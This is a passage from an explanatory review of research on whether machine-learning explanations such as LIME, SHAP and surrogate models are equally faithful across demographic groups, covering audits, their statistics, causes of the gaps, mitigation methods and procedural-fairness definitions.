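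The gap from average also depends on the sizes of the groups. With 900 men and 100 women, the overall fidelity rises to 93%, and the women are 18 points below it. With 100 men and 900 women, it falls to 77%, and the women are only 2 points below it, though their explanations are as bad as before. With two groups, the gap from average equals the gap between the groups multiplied by the better-served group's share of the population. An auditor who checks only the gap from average will therefore tend to miss poor explanations given to a majority.

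### The fidelity audit

Balagopalan and colleagues used four datasets covering incomes, law students' bar exam results, deaths in intensive care, and reoffending. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer, and withheld sex and race from both. They applied two local explainers, LIME and SHAP, and two global surrogates, an additive model and a small decision tree. They repeated everything five times and checked fidelity on people whose data had not been used to train either the model or the surrogate.

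The table gives the neural network results in percentage points of agreement between surrogate and model. The first number in each cell is the gap from average, and the second is the mean gap between groups.

| What the model predicts, and the groups | LIME | Additive model | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000, by sex | 6.9 / 20.6 | 0.8 / 2.4 | 1.1 / 3.4 |
| Passing the bar exam, by race (five groups) | 21.4 / 12.2 | 13.5 / 7.3 | 11.5 / 7.4 |
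| Death in intensive care, by sex | 0.8 / 1.4 | 1.2 / 2.2 | 1.1 / 2.0 |
| Reoffending, by race (two groups) | 0.9 / 2.4 | 0.2 / 0.6 | 0.9 / 2.3 |

The largest gap from average was 21.4 points, for LIME on the law school data. For logistic regression, no gap from average exceeded 3.7 points and no mean gap between groups exceeded 4.5. A linear surrogate can imitate a logistic regression closely for everyone, so its accuracy differs less between groups.

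The law school figure depends heavily on how the team trained the model. In these data 95% of students pass, and ordinary models predicted failure for fewer than 1%. The team therefore duplicated the records of students who failed until both outcomes were equally common. This step raised the mean gap between groups for LIME and the neural network from 2.9 points to 12.2, but it lowered the decision tree's gap, measured by AUROC, from 21.7 points to 5.8.

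The worst-served group was sometimes the largest. On the income data, LIME's gap from average is a third of its gap between the sexes, so the better-served sex must make up about a third of the people. That sex is women, so LIME's explanations were less accurate for men. For the global surrogates, Balagopalan and colleagues list the worst-served group in all 16 combinations of dataset, model and surrogate. It was the smallest group in 6 cases, the largest in 7, and a racial group of intermediate size in the other 3. Checking only the smallest group would therefore have missed the worst-served group in most cases.

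The audit describes most of its gaps as statistically significant, but its test cannot support this. The team used a one-sided Wilcoxon test, which checks whether values tend to lie above zero, but a gap defined as an absolute difference can never lie below zero. If the gap is positive in all five runs, the p-value is 1/32, or about 0.03, even when the gap is pure sampling noise. The sizes of the gaps are better evidence. With about 2,100 patients in the intensive-care test set, a surrogate with a true fidelity of 95% for both sexes would still show an average gap of about 0.8 points if the sexes were equally common. Gaps of around 1 point on those data are therefore weak evidence of a real difference. The 20.6-point gap on income, which varied by only about 2 points from run to run, is far too large to be due to chance.

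### Why SHAP had no gaps

SHAP's fidelity gaps were zero in every setting because its contributions always add up to the model's prediction. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that the sum differed from the prediction by at most 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ across 3,240 explanations. It notes that this match holds "by construction" and provides no information about stability. A bank could therefore advertise a fidelity gap of zero without knowing whether its letters named the right reasons.

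The guarantee also disappears when the explanation is short, as a letter to an applicant has to be. Balagopalan and colleagues found that the gaps for both SHAP and LIME grew when explanations of the intensive-care model used fewer of its 49 features. The bank's score shows how dropping a feature can mislead. An applicant who earns 50 and owes 16 scores 52 points, 2 short of the pass mark. SHAP gives her +20 for income and −18 for debt. An explanation that includes only the larger contribution puts her at 70 points, well above the mark, and omits her debt, the only reason for her refusal. If people with high incomes and high debts are more common in one group, that group will get more misleading explanations like hers.

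### What a gap might cost

To estimate the consequences, Balagopalan and colleagues simulated a law school admissions officer who sees a model's prediction and an explanation for each applicant. They held average fidelity at 85% and varied the fidelity for each sex by up to 15 points from that average. They report that, with around 60,000 applicants a year, unfair explanations alone would lead to over 200 wrong admissions or rejections.

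This result depends on four assumed probabilities that the officer decides correctly:

| | Good explanation | Poor explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 92.8% | 90% |
| Model is wrong | 65.0% | 68% |

The two figures for good explanations come from a user study by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which people used LIME explanations to judge the sentiment of beer reviews. The figures for poor explanations are guesses that the team considered reasonable. They rest on the assumption that a poor explanation hurts when the model is right and helps when it is wrong, because it may reveal the model's error. In the hospital example, by contrast, a poor explanation hides the model's faults from the doctor.

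The assumed effects are also small. If the model is right 95% of the time, a group with 70% fidelity gets about 0.8 percentage points more wrong decisions than a group with 100% fidelity, or about 230 more among 30,000 applicants. The published figure therefore seems to describe the widest gap in the simulation. Because average fidelity stays at 85%, one sex gains about as many correct decisions as the other loses, so the total number of mistakes hardly changes. Balagopalan and colleagues say that their assumptions are strong and that only studies with real decision-makers could confirm the effect.

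### The audit of five measures

Dai and colleagues covered more explainers and more aspects of explanation quality. They used data on German loan applicants and Portuguese students, divided by sex, and the COMPAS data on defendants, divided by race. They trained a logistic regression and a three-layer neural network on each dataset.

They compared six explainers. LIME, SHAP and MAPLE build a simple local approximation of the model. The other three use the model's gradient, the rate at which its output changes as a feature changes. Vanilla Gradients reports the gradient itself, and SmoothGrad averages it over noisy copies of the case. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients on a path from a reference case to the person's case and multiplies the result by the distance between the two.

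Dai and colleagues made 162 comparisons between groups across all the measures and report 30 of them, or 18.5%, as statistically significant. The last column below shows how many significant results to expect if no real differences existed.

| Measure | Comparisons | Significant | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth fidelity | 18 | 2 | 0.6 to 0.9 |
| Prediction-gap fidelity | 36 | 11 | 1.1 to 1.8 |
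| Instability | 36 | 5 | 1.1 to 1.8 |
| Inconsistency | 36 | 1 | 1.1 to 1.8 |
| Complexity | 36 | 11 | 1.1 to 1.8 |
| All | 162 | 30 | 5 to 8 |

If the groups did not differ, about 5 of the 162 tests would still have p-values below 0.05 by chance. Dai and colleagues repeated each experiment five times with different random splits of the data, then compared the five averages for one group with the five for the other in a Mann–Whitney test, which uses only their ranking. Ten ranked values can be divided into two sets of five in 252 ways. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/252, or 0.008, which occurs when every value for one group is above every value for the other. The next possible values are 0.016, 0.032 and 0.056. Because none falls between 0.032 and 0.05, the false-positive rate is about 3.2%, rather than the 5% that would produce about 8 false positives.

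Thirty is well above either number, so the gaps are probably not all accidental, but it is much harder to tell which ones are real. The audit reports no correction for multiple tests. Bonferroni's method, the strictest common correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0003 here. The smallest p-value possible with five runs is far above that, so no gap would have counted as significant. Eight runs for each group would have made a significant result possible. The milder Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. With the published p-values, it leaves no findings if that share must stay below 5%, and 27 if it may reach 10%.

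The comparisons also overlap because they use the same trained models and test cases across several measures and explainers, so one unusual split can create several significant results. All five runs draw on the same people, so a quirk of the thousand loan applicants in the German data could recur in every run even if it doesn't hold for other applicants.

Eleven of the 30 significant results concern complexity, where a difference between groups may accurately reflect the model. The other 19, out of 126 comparisons, would count more clearly against the explainer, and only 4 to 6 would be expected by chance. These 19 include 11 gaps in prediction-gap fidelity, 7 of which occurred with neural networks. This fits the other audit's finding that surrogates work less well for complex models.

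Dai and colleagues found disparities most often with Integrated Gradients (33% of its comparisons) and SHAP (30%), and least often with MAPLE (4%). SHAP was therefore among the worst explainers in one audit but had no gaps in the other. The two teams measured different things, and the choice of measure may explain part of SHAP's poor result. The only two significant gaps in ground-truth fidelity were for SHAP and Integrated Gradients on the German data. Both explainers account for how far a person is from a reference case, but the model's weights do not. The gaps could simply mean that men and women in those data differ from the reference in different ways.

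### Later audits

The 2022 audits covered small models and tables of data. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) followed up their results for LIME and looked for causes. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) ran the most extensive test on other kinds of data. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, they used six explainers on five language models that classify text, assessed the explanations with seven measures of quality, and repeated each experiment five times.

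Two of the four datasets consist of pairs of sentences that differ only in gendered words, such as "he" and "she", and the model's task is to recognise the gender. The third also contains pairs, such as one sentence about a male chief financial officer who cut budgets ruthlessly and another about a female one, and the model must decide whether a sentence fits a stereotype. The fourth is COMPAS, rewritten as text. Gender plays a smaller part in the last two tasks than in the first two.

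Of 5,040 comparisons between male and female inputs, 72.4% showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 5% expected by chance. These tests compared scores for large numbers of individual inputs instead of five averages, so they could detect even trivial differences. Dhaini and colleagues therefore also counted differences of at least 0.2 standard deviations, which appeared in 54.8% of comparisons. That threshold is still modest. If two groups' scores follow bell curves with averages 0.2 standard deviations apart, a random member of the better-served group scores higher than a random member of the other about 56% of the time.

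They conclude that the explainers themselves contribute to the disparity, because it still appeared in more than 80% of runs when they trained two of the models from scratch on the balanced pairs. This is suggestive, but a model trained on balanced data can still treat male and female words differently. For example, it could learn to classify sentences with female words as female and all others as male. Deleting "she" would then change its answer but deleting "he" would not, so the two explanations could get different scores even if both described the model perfectly.

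Researchers in medical imaging have begun to add controls for problems like this. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) audits heat maps meant to show which parts of a mammogram a classifier relied on. It compares them with a map that uses no classifier and just marks small spots that stand out from their surroundings. A gap between groups needs an explanation beyond the images themselves only if it is larger than the gap for this simpler map. The audit also swaps in networks with random weights to see whether a gap requires a trained model. Another test fills in the lesion with surrounding tissue, does the same to similar patches elsewhere, and compares the effects on the classifier's score. If erasing the lesion changes the score no more than erasing other tissue does, a heat map that doesn't mark the lesion may still be accurate.

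Such audits are still rare. *Beyond Predictive Fairness* (2026), on screening for diabetic eye disease, says that quantitative comparisons of attributions across demographic groups are limited. Its own score measures how similar the groups' attributions are, so it cannot show which group's attributions are more accurate.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) tested how accurately five language models turned SHAP results into written explanations. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, 19 disparities in accuracy between groups remained. None involved the two most accurate models, which made too few mistakes for the groups to differ much. This suggests that a more accurate explainer can sometimes remove a gap without any special attention to groups.

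### Measures that disagree

All these audits depend on researchers being able to tell how faithful an explanation is. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that three standard criteria can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for the decision it made, and let $R$ be the features that the explanation lists as most important.

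- **Infidelity** treats the contributions as forecasts of how the score will change when the features change, and averages the squared errors of these forecasts. Lower is better.
- **Sufficiency** is $s(x) - s(x^{R})$, the fall in the score when only the named features remain. Lower is better, because the named features should support the decision on their own.
- **Comprehensiveness** is $s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$, the fall in the score when the named features are removed. Higher is better, because the decision should depend on them.

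In an example from *Fair Explanations*, a model with four features gives a case 20 points. Removing each feature on its own lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 points. The example compares three explanations, each naming its two highest-ranked features. The best result under each criterion is in bold.

| Explanation | Contributions | Features named | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
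| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Explanation A perfectly predicts the effect of changing any single feature. But it does worst on sufficiency, because the features work in combination and the two it names add only 1 point when the other two are missing. B and C are badly wrong about the first feature but still do best on the other two criteria.

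The same conflict can change which group appears to get worse explanations. Suppose an explainer gives men explanations like A and women explanations like B, for cases that the model scores the same. Women get worse explanations as measured by infidelity, but men get worse ones as measured by sufficiency and slightly worse ones as measured by comprehensiveness. An auditor who used only one criterion could report discrimination against either sex, depending on the criterion chosen.

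A similar but milder effect appears with real data. On COMPAS, Dhaini and colleagues found significant gender gaps in 63% of runs when they measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency by deleting whole words, but in fewer than 40% when they only weakened each word in proportion to its importance. On the stereotype sentences, the share fell from 71.5% to below 20%. They used the weakening method because text with deleted words can look unlike anything the model has learned from. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes the same problem in medical images, where replacing pixels with a fixed value can distort test results. If such edits disrupt one group's cases more than another's, the test itself can create a gap.

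Shanklin and colleagues analyse eight criteria without concluding that one is right and the others wrong. They find that each involves three choices: which altered cases to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Requiring an explanation to be accurate leaves these choices open, because a list of features can mean several things, such as that the decision depended on those features or that they were enough to produce it. The choices have to be based on what the explanation is for.

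The main case in "Fair Explanations" concerns letters to refused loan applicants. In one example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. A Shapley method splits the joint effect into 2 points each, so a letter with room for two reasons names missed payments and recent applications. Correcting those would remove 5.5 points. Correcting missed payments and heavy credit use would remove 7, because the whole joint effect would disappear, so comprehensiveness favours a letter naming those two reasons.

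For an applicant with a long credit history, there is no joint effect, and both approaches give the same two reasons. If most applicants with short histories are young, an audit based on comprehensiveness will find that the bank's letters are less accurate for young applicants, while an audit that uses the Shapley division as the correct account of the decision will find no gap.

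## Why do the gaps arise, and can they be closed?

When women get less accurate explanations than men, the cause may be the explainer, or the model and its data. The bank needs to know which before it pays for a fix.

### Straight lines and bends

LIME fits a straight line to the model's behaviour near one person, which works only where that behaviour is nearly straight. Suppose the bank's model gives 2 points for each £1,000 of income up to £40,000 and nothing for income above that. For a woman earning £25,000, nearly all of LIME's altered copies lie on the sloping part, so the line correctly gives 2 points per £1,000. For a man earning £40,000, half the copies lie on each side of the bend, and the best straight line gives 1 point per £1,000. That is wrong in both directions, because a pay rise would gain him nothing and a pay cut would lose him 2 points per £1,000. If more men than women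 earn about £40,000, men will get worse explanations on average, even though the model does not use sex.

A linear global surrogate has the same weakness. *Faithful to What?* (2025) trained a neural network on California housing data and a linear surrogate to imitate it. The surrogate's fidelity score was about 0.65 on ordinary test data and in high-income areas, but only 0.289 in the poorest areas, where the network was highly nonlinear. Income is not usually a protected attribute, but any group concentrated in poor areas would get less faithful explanations.

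An auditor can also miss a bend by measuring in the wrong place. In one experiment, *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) found that a local surrogate matched its model much less well near the person than across the neighbourhood. Most sampled points lay farther away, where agreement was better, so they dominated the average. Two audits of the same letters could therefore report different gaps if one scored the surrogate at the applicant and the other scored it across her neighbourhood.

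### Scarce data, shifts and missing features

In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues tested several possible causes one at a time. They simulated 20,000 people in two groups, so that they knew how the outcome depended on each person's features. They trained a logistic regression and a neural network, each with and without the person's group as an input. They then explained each model with LIME and compared how often LIME's surrogates agreed with the model in each group. They repeated every test with five random seeds.

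The table gives the gaps between the groups for the neural network, in percentage points.

| What the team varied | Network without the group | Network with the group |
|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged group's share of the training data, from 5% to 50% | 0.19 → 0.19 | at most 1.6, falling to 1.1 |
| Overlap between that group's training and test data, from 20% to 100% | 0.84 → 0.18 | 4.46 → 0.18 |
| Difference between the groups' rules, from moderate to high | 3.70 → 27.63 | 1.47 → 5.92 |

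Scarce data had little effect. LIME fits its line to copies that it makes, so a shortage of women in the bank's records affects explanations for women mainly by affecting the model.

A shift between the training data and the data the model was used on widened the gap more. The team removed members of the disadvantaged group who had low values of one feature from the training data but kept them in the test data. A bank would face the same shift if it had lent only to women with high incomes and then let all women apply. The gap was largest when the network also took group membership as an input.

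With full overlap and equal numbers, the scarce-data test and the shift test should be practically the same experiment. But the network that takes the group as an input has a gap of 1.1 points in one and 0.18 in the other, so differences of about a point mean little here.

By far the largest gaps appeared when the same feature meant different things in the two groups. In the most extreme version, one feature had a weight of 0.5 towards the outcome in one group and 1.5 against it in the other. The gap for logistic regression never rose above 0.55 points in the moderate and high versions. This is a doubtful advantage. A logistic regression can't represent two opposite rules without the group as an input, so it missed the pattern, and that made it easy to explain.

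Leaving out a feature widened the gap more when that feature had a larger effect on the outcome. As the effect increased from 0.5 to 1.5, the gap for a network without the feature rose from 0.27 to 1.55 points, while the gap for a network with the feature stayed close to 0.1.

When Mhasawade and colleagues repeated the tests on the income data from the earlier audits, the results did not closely match the simulation. Withholding sex from the network narrowed the gap from 7.8 to 6.7 points, and withholding nationality narrowed it from 8.3 to 7.0. In the simulation, leaving out such information had widened the gap. Restricting the range of men's working hours in the training data widened the gap for one version of the network and narrowed it for the other. The simulation shows what can cause a gap, but not what causes it in a particular dataset, and it covers only LIME.

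The small effect of scarce data fits poorly with a popular account of these gaps. Popoola and Sheppard describe a causal chain in which a lack of training data about minorities eventually leads to less faithful explanations for them. Their survey misreports its main evidence, *Explainability for fair machine learning* (Begley, Schwedes and colleagues, 2020), as finding that SHAP and LIME were less faithful and less stable for minority patients. That paper used data on incomes and COMPAS defendants, not patients, and did not compare the quality of explanations between groups.

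Begley and colleagues' paper is about finding the sources of unfairness in a model. SHAP normally divides up one person's score, but they adapted the same formula to divide a model's demographic parity gap among its features. In one test, they retrained an income model until its output no longer depended directly on sex. The parity gap hardly moved, from 0.193 to 0.184, and the contributions of the marital status and relationship features rose. Minority patients may well get worse explanations, but the evidence for that has to come from other research.

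### Group information in other features

Marital status could replace sex in that model because it carries information about sex. Such proxies may also explain the 27.63-point gap in the simulation. There, one feature, $L$, was built from the other, $C$:

$$L = 0.7A + 0.3C + \text{noise}$$

where $A$ is 1 for the advantaged group and 0 for the disadvantaged one. Subtracting $0.3C$ from $L$ leaves a number near 0.7 for one group and near 0 for the other. A network without the group as an input can therefore learn one rule for people near 0.7 and the opposite rule for people near 0. LIME's straight line cannot follow a rule that reverses partway, and it has no separate group feature to absorb part of the change.

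Balagopalan and colleagues tested the role of proxies on real data. In all four of their datasets, they could predict who belonged to the smallest group from the ordinary features much better than chance. For the intensive-care data, they kept only ten features that carried almost no information about sex, and the agreement gaps for the global surrogates fell to between 0 and 0.6 points. Gaps of up to 6.6 points in AUROC remained for the decision trees, which the team attributes to the model now flagging only about 3% of patients. On the law school data, the same procedure removed so much information that every model predicted one outcome for everybody, which reduced the gaps to zero but made the explanations worthless.

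They also tried removing group information during training, using a method called adversarial debiasing. A second model predicts each person's group from the first model's predictions, and the first model is trained to make the second less accurate. On the law school data, this reduced the decision tree's agreement gap from 7.4 to 0.8 points. However, the debiased model predicted that over 99% of students would pass the bar exam, so a surrogate could match it almost perfectly by always predicting a pass.

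The tree looks worse on AUROC, where its gap rose from 5.8 to 7.0 points after debiasing, while the additive model's gap fell from 5.2 to 1.4. Debiasing can therefore make a model easier to explain equally well across groups, but the choice of surrogate still matters, and agreement is a poor test when the model gives nearly the same output for every input.

### Retraining the surrogate

A bank that is satisfied with its model can try to improve only the surrogate. Balagopalan and colleagues combined LIME with Just Train Twice. The combined method fits LIME's linear model, duplicates the altered copies for which the linear model gives the wrong decision, and then fits the linear model again. With neural networks, this narrowed the gaps on three of the four datasets but not on the reoffending data.

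The improvement was modest. Only the change on the income data was statistically significant, at the lenient threshold of 0.1, and gaps of 1 to 2 points remained. The comparison uses AUROC, and by that measure LIME's gap on the income data started at only 3.0 points. The second line is also straight, so giving the mistakes extra weight moves it towards them and may move it away from other points.

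For the decision trees, the team duplicated randomly chosen members of the smaller groups until all groups were the same size. This did not help on most datasets. On the intensive-care data, it looked promising for the neural network but substantially widened the gap for logistic regression. One likely reason is that the smallest group was often not the worst served, so the duplication often gave extra weight to people whose explanations were already better.

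### Aligning the groups inside the model

Zhao and colleagues change the model so that its explanations become equally good. They use two measures, and both depend on the $K$ percent of people who have the best explanations. Ratio-based explanation fairness compares the share of each group that falls within this top $K$ percent:

$$\Delta_{\text{REF}} = |P(\hat{q}=1 \mid s=0) - P(\hat{q}=1 \mid s=1)|$$

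Here $s$ is the group, and $\hat{q}$ is 1 for people in the top $K$ percent and 0 for everyone else. Value-based explanation fairness compares the average quality of the explanations within the top $K$ percent:

$$\Delta_{\text{VEF}} = \left|\frac{1}{|G_0^K|}\sum_{i \in G_0^K} EQ_i - \frac{1}{|G_1^K|}\sum_{i \in G_1^K} EQ_i\right|$$

$EQ_i$ is the quality of person $i$'s explanation, and $G_s^K$ contains the members of group $s$ who are in the top $K$ percent.

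Both measures can be zero while one group gets much worse explanations. Suppose $K$ is 50 and there are ten men and ten women. Five men and five women have explanations of quality 0.9 and make up the top half. The other five men have explanations of quality 0.8, and the other five women 0.1. The groups have equal shares of the top half and equal quality within it, but their overall averages are 0.85 for men and 0.50 for women. Popoola and Sheppard restate the value-based measure as a difference between whole-group averages, which would show this gap of 0.35, but their version differs from the published definition.

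To score an explanation, Zhao and colleagues mask the feature that it ranks highest and run the model again. The explanation gets 1 if a correct prediction becomes wrong, 0 if the prediction stays the same, and −1 if a wrong prediction becomes correct. Their Comprehensive Fairness Algorithm then trains the model by repeating these steps:

1. The first part of the network, the encoder, turns each person's features into a list of numbers called a representation, from which the second part makes a prediction.
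2. An explainer ranks the features, and the algorithm sets each person's top feature to zero.
3. The encoder produces a second representation from the masked features.
4. The algorithm measures the distance between the two groups' representations, once before masking and once after.
5. It adjusts the network to reduce a weighted sum of its prediction errors and these two distances.

In symbols, it minimises

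$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_u + \lambda\,[D(H_0, H_1) + D(H_0^m, H_1^m)]$$

where $\mathcal{L}_u$ measures the prediction errors, $H_0$ and $H_1$ are the groups' representations, $m$ marks the masked versions, and $\lambda$ sets how much the distances count. The idea is that if the groups have similar representations both with and without their most important features, masking should affect the predictions for both groups in about the same way. The distance before masking also serves as an ordinary fairness penalty, because similar representations lead to similar decisions.

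The tests covered four datasets and compared the new algorithm with an ordinary neural network and two existing methods for fair decisions, Reduction and Reweight. The table shows the change from the ordinary network to the new algorithm. The numbers are gaps in percentage points, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Ratio-based gap | Value-based gap | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 4.5 → 2.0 | 2.1 → 2.7 | 6.1 → 1.2 |
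| German loans | 4.5 → 10.0 | 8.9 → 12.9 | 39.8 → 7.2 |
| Portuguese course | 8.7 → 4.7 | 4.4 → 4.7 | 2.1 → 1.0 |
| Mathematics course | 9.6 → 6.1 | 4.2 → 4.0 | 2.1 → 4.6 |

The algorithm had the best overall score on every dataset, but that score combines predictive performance, fair decisions and fair explanations. It never had the smallest explanation gap of the four methods, on either explanation measure or any of the four datasets. On the German loans, it made decisions much more equal but explanations less equal. Many of these figures also vary widely between runs; the value-based gap on the German loans, for example, has a standard deviation of 9 points. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm does not always do best on explanation fairness, and attribute this partly to choosing its settings by the overall score.

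### Is the model or the explainer at fault?

Zhao and colleagues hold that a gap in explanation quality indicates a biased model. The audit by Balagopalan and colleagues gives some support for a connection. Its largest fidelity gaps occurred on the income and law school data, where the models' decisions were also unequal, and debiasing the models usually reduced the gaps. But the audit's unfair model for predicting reoffending had almost no fidelity gap, and the gap for one intensive-care model depended on the surrogate, so it cannot have come from the model alone.

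The masking test can create a gap even when the model ignores group membership and the explainer makes no mistakes. Suppose the bank uses its original score of 2 × income − 3 × debt, with a pass mark of 54. A man who earns 60 and owes nothing scores 120, and a woman who earns 45 and owes 10 scores 60. Both would repay, and SHAP correctly ranks income first for both. If masking replaces income with the average of 40, the man still passes with 80, but the woman fails with 50. His explanation therefore gets a quality score of 0 and hers gets 1. If men tend to pass by a wide margin and women narrowly, men's explanations will score worse on the test.

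Keeping the model fixed and trying several explainers is more informative. If a better explainer closes the gap, the bank should switch to it. If the gap persists, the model probably follows a more complicated rule for that group, and someone has to examine whether the rule is justified. The bend at £40,000 makes decisions about people who earn about that much harder to explain, but it does not by itself discriminate against them.

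Van den Bulck and colleagues separated causes in a similar way for explanations written by language models, by disclosing, withholding or swapping a person's protected attribute while leaving everything else the same. They traced gaps in accuracy to people's feature values and most other gaps to disclosure of the attribute. The remedy for the accuracy gaps was a more faithful language model, and the remedy for the gaps from disclosure was to withhold the attribute.

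### Levelling down

The easiest way to make explanations equal is to make the better ones worse, which philosophers call levelling down. No woman would benefit if the bank gave more men the wrong reasons. Suppose the bank can choose among four surrogates to explain its refusals of 100 men and 100 women:

| Surrogate | Fidelity for men | Fidelity for women | Gap | Fidelity for worst-served group | Errors among 200 people |
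|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 95% | 75% | 20 | 75% | 30 |
| Deliberately worsened | 75% | 75% | 0 | 75% | 50 |
| Equal | 80% | 80% | 0 | 80% | 40 |
| Improved | 90% | 82% | 8 | 82% | 28 |

A rule that only minimises the gap ranks the deliberately worsened surrogate the same as the equal one, and ranks both above the improved surrogate, even though the improved one is better for both groups. A rule that maximises fidelity for the worst-served group selects the improved surrogate. Balagopalan and colleagues used this rule to choose the settings for their retrained surrogates.

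The second rule also has drawbacks. Under it, a surrogate with 83% fidelity for both groups would rank above the improved one, even though men would lose 7 points and women would gain 1. So would a surrogate with 99% for men and 83% for women, although the gap would double to 16 points. A bank can limit both problems by first maximising fidelity for the worst-served group, then weighing overall accuracy against the remaining gap to choose among surrogates that do about equally well on that measure.

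Equality matters more in its own right when people compete. If a law school has a fixed number of places and rejected applicants can reapply, giving men more accurate advice than women helps men take places that women would otherwise get. Making the men's advice worse would then benefit some women, but improving the women's advice would also help them without misleading anyone. For most loans and nearly all medical decisions, giving one person an accurate explanation leaves no one else worse off.

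Recent work on hate-speech classifiers suggests that a gap can narrow while explanations improve. In *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert trained the language model RoBERTa on about 20,000 social media posts. They added an adversary trained to predict which of eight groups a post was about, as in the debiasing described above, and a task that taught the model to mark the words human readers had given as their reasons.

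They scored explanations from 0 to 1 by their agreement with the human reasons. With Integrated Gradients as the explainer, the largest difference between groups fell from 0.06 to 0.03. By separating the additions, they found that the adversary did most to narrow the gap and the human reasons did most to raise agreement:

| Training | Average agreement | Largest gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
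| Ordinary | 0.55 | 0.058 |
| With human reasons | 0.58 | 0.052 |
| With adversary | 0.56 | 0.036 |
| With both | 0.59 | 0.030 |

The full method also classified posts slightly better than ordinary training. Doubling the adversary's weight narrowed the gap further, to 0.024, but lowered the classifier's F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, from 0.739 to 0.733.

The worst-served groups did gain, as the lowest group score rose from 0.56 to 0.60 in the detailed results and from 0.55 to 0.57 in the paper's summary. It is less clear whether the best-served group gained too, because the score for posts about women rose from 0.61 to 0.63 in the detailed results but fell to 0.60 in the summary. The figures for BERT, an older model in the comparison, are also inconsistent. The reported gap is 0.08, but its highest and lowest group scores, 0.58 and 0.47, differ by 0.11.

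More importantly, these scores do not measure fidelity, so they cannot show whether the model came to rely on the words people marked. Perturbation tests for each group, before and after training, could help determine this.

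## Should people who differ only in group receive the same explanation?

An accurate explanation can reveal that a bank judged similar people by different standards. Suppose a bank gives loan applicants one point for every £1,000, but counts only income for men and only savings for women. A man and a woman each earn £60,000 and have £60,000 in savings, so both score 60 points and get a loan. If the bank explains its decisions accurately in its letters, it will tell the man that he got the loan because of his income and the woman that she got it because of her savings.

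The difference matters even though both got the loan. To qualify again next year, the man must keep his income but could spend his savings on a house, while the woman must keep her savings but could give up work. Comparing approval rates may not reveal this difference, because the bank approves equal shares of men and women if men's incomes are distributed in the same way as women's savings.

The objection to this bank concerns procedural fairness, or how fairly it reaches its decisions. Popoola and Sheppard trace the idea to the psychologist Leventhal, who in 1980 identified consistency (applying the same rules to everyone at all times) as a core part of a fair procedure. The metrics in this section measure only consistency, so a bank that scored everyone by one formula but refused to hear appeals would pass them.

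In an early definition for machine learning, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2018) measured a model's procedural fairness by the share of people who think it fair for the model to use every one of its features. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) object in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* that this definition considers a model's inputs but ignores how the model uses them. A network may receive race as an input and hardly use it. They instead require that a model use similar decision processes for similar people from different groups, and they use explanations to check whether it does.

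### Conditional invariance

The survey by Popoola and Sheppard puts the demand in its most general form. Let $E$ be the explanation a person receives, $A$ the person's group, and $R$ the features that are relevant to the task. Explanations are fair if

$$E \perp A \mid R$$

where $\perp$ stands for independence. In words, among people with the same relevant features, each possible explanation is equally likely whatever a person's group. To check this, the bank could take all applicants who earn £40,000 and owe £10,000, and separate the men from the women. If 30% of the men get a letter that gives a short employment history as the main reason, 30% of the women should too. The condition compares distributions because people who are alike in all relevant features can still differ in others.

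The result therefore depends on which features count as relevant. Popoola and Sheppard include everything except the protected attribute and its proxies. Suppose the bank returns to its original score of 2 × income − 3 × debt but deducts 5 points for part-time work, which is more common among women. If part-time work counts as relevant, the condition compares part-timers only with other part-timers, who all lose 5 points, so the explanations are fair. If it counts as a proxy for sex, the same explanations of the same model are unfair, because the condition compares everyone with the same income and debts, and more of the women lose 5 points.

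At one extreme, every feature except sex counts as relevant. Any deterministic model and explainer that ignore sex then pass automatically, however heavily the model relies on proxies. At the other extreme, every feature that carries information about sex, possibly including income, counts as a proxy. If no relevant features are left, the condition becomes Equal Treatment, which requires explanations to be independent of the group. Someone has to choose a position between these extremes, and the definition doesn't specify how.

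The protected attribute can be medically relevant. A haemoglobin level of 12.5 grams per decilitre is usually normal for a woman but low for a man. A model whose explanations list this level as a reason to test a man for anaemia, but not a woman, violates the condition while following sound medical practice.

The condition also does not require explanations to be accurate. A bank that told every applicant only "the decision was based on your finances" would satisfy it. With the income-and-savings score, the bank could send both applicants a letter that gives equal credit to income and savings, and the letters would match but both be wrong. Identical explanations are worth having only if they describe the model accurately, so the bank has to change the model and not just the letters.

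### The five axioms

Popoola and Sheppard also propose five axioms that a fair explanation system should satisfy:

1. Process consistency: similar people from different groups get similar explanations.
2. Counterfactual stability: a person's explanation stays about the same if only the protected attribute changes.
3. Distributional parity: the explanations given to one group as a whole have about the same distribution as those given to another.
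4. Actionability symmetry: acting on an explanation costs each group the same on average.
5. Epistemic accessibility: each group is equally able to understand, contest and act on its explanations.

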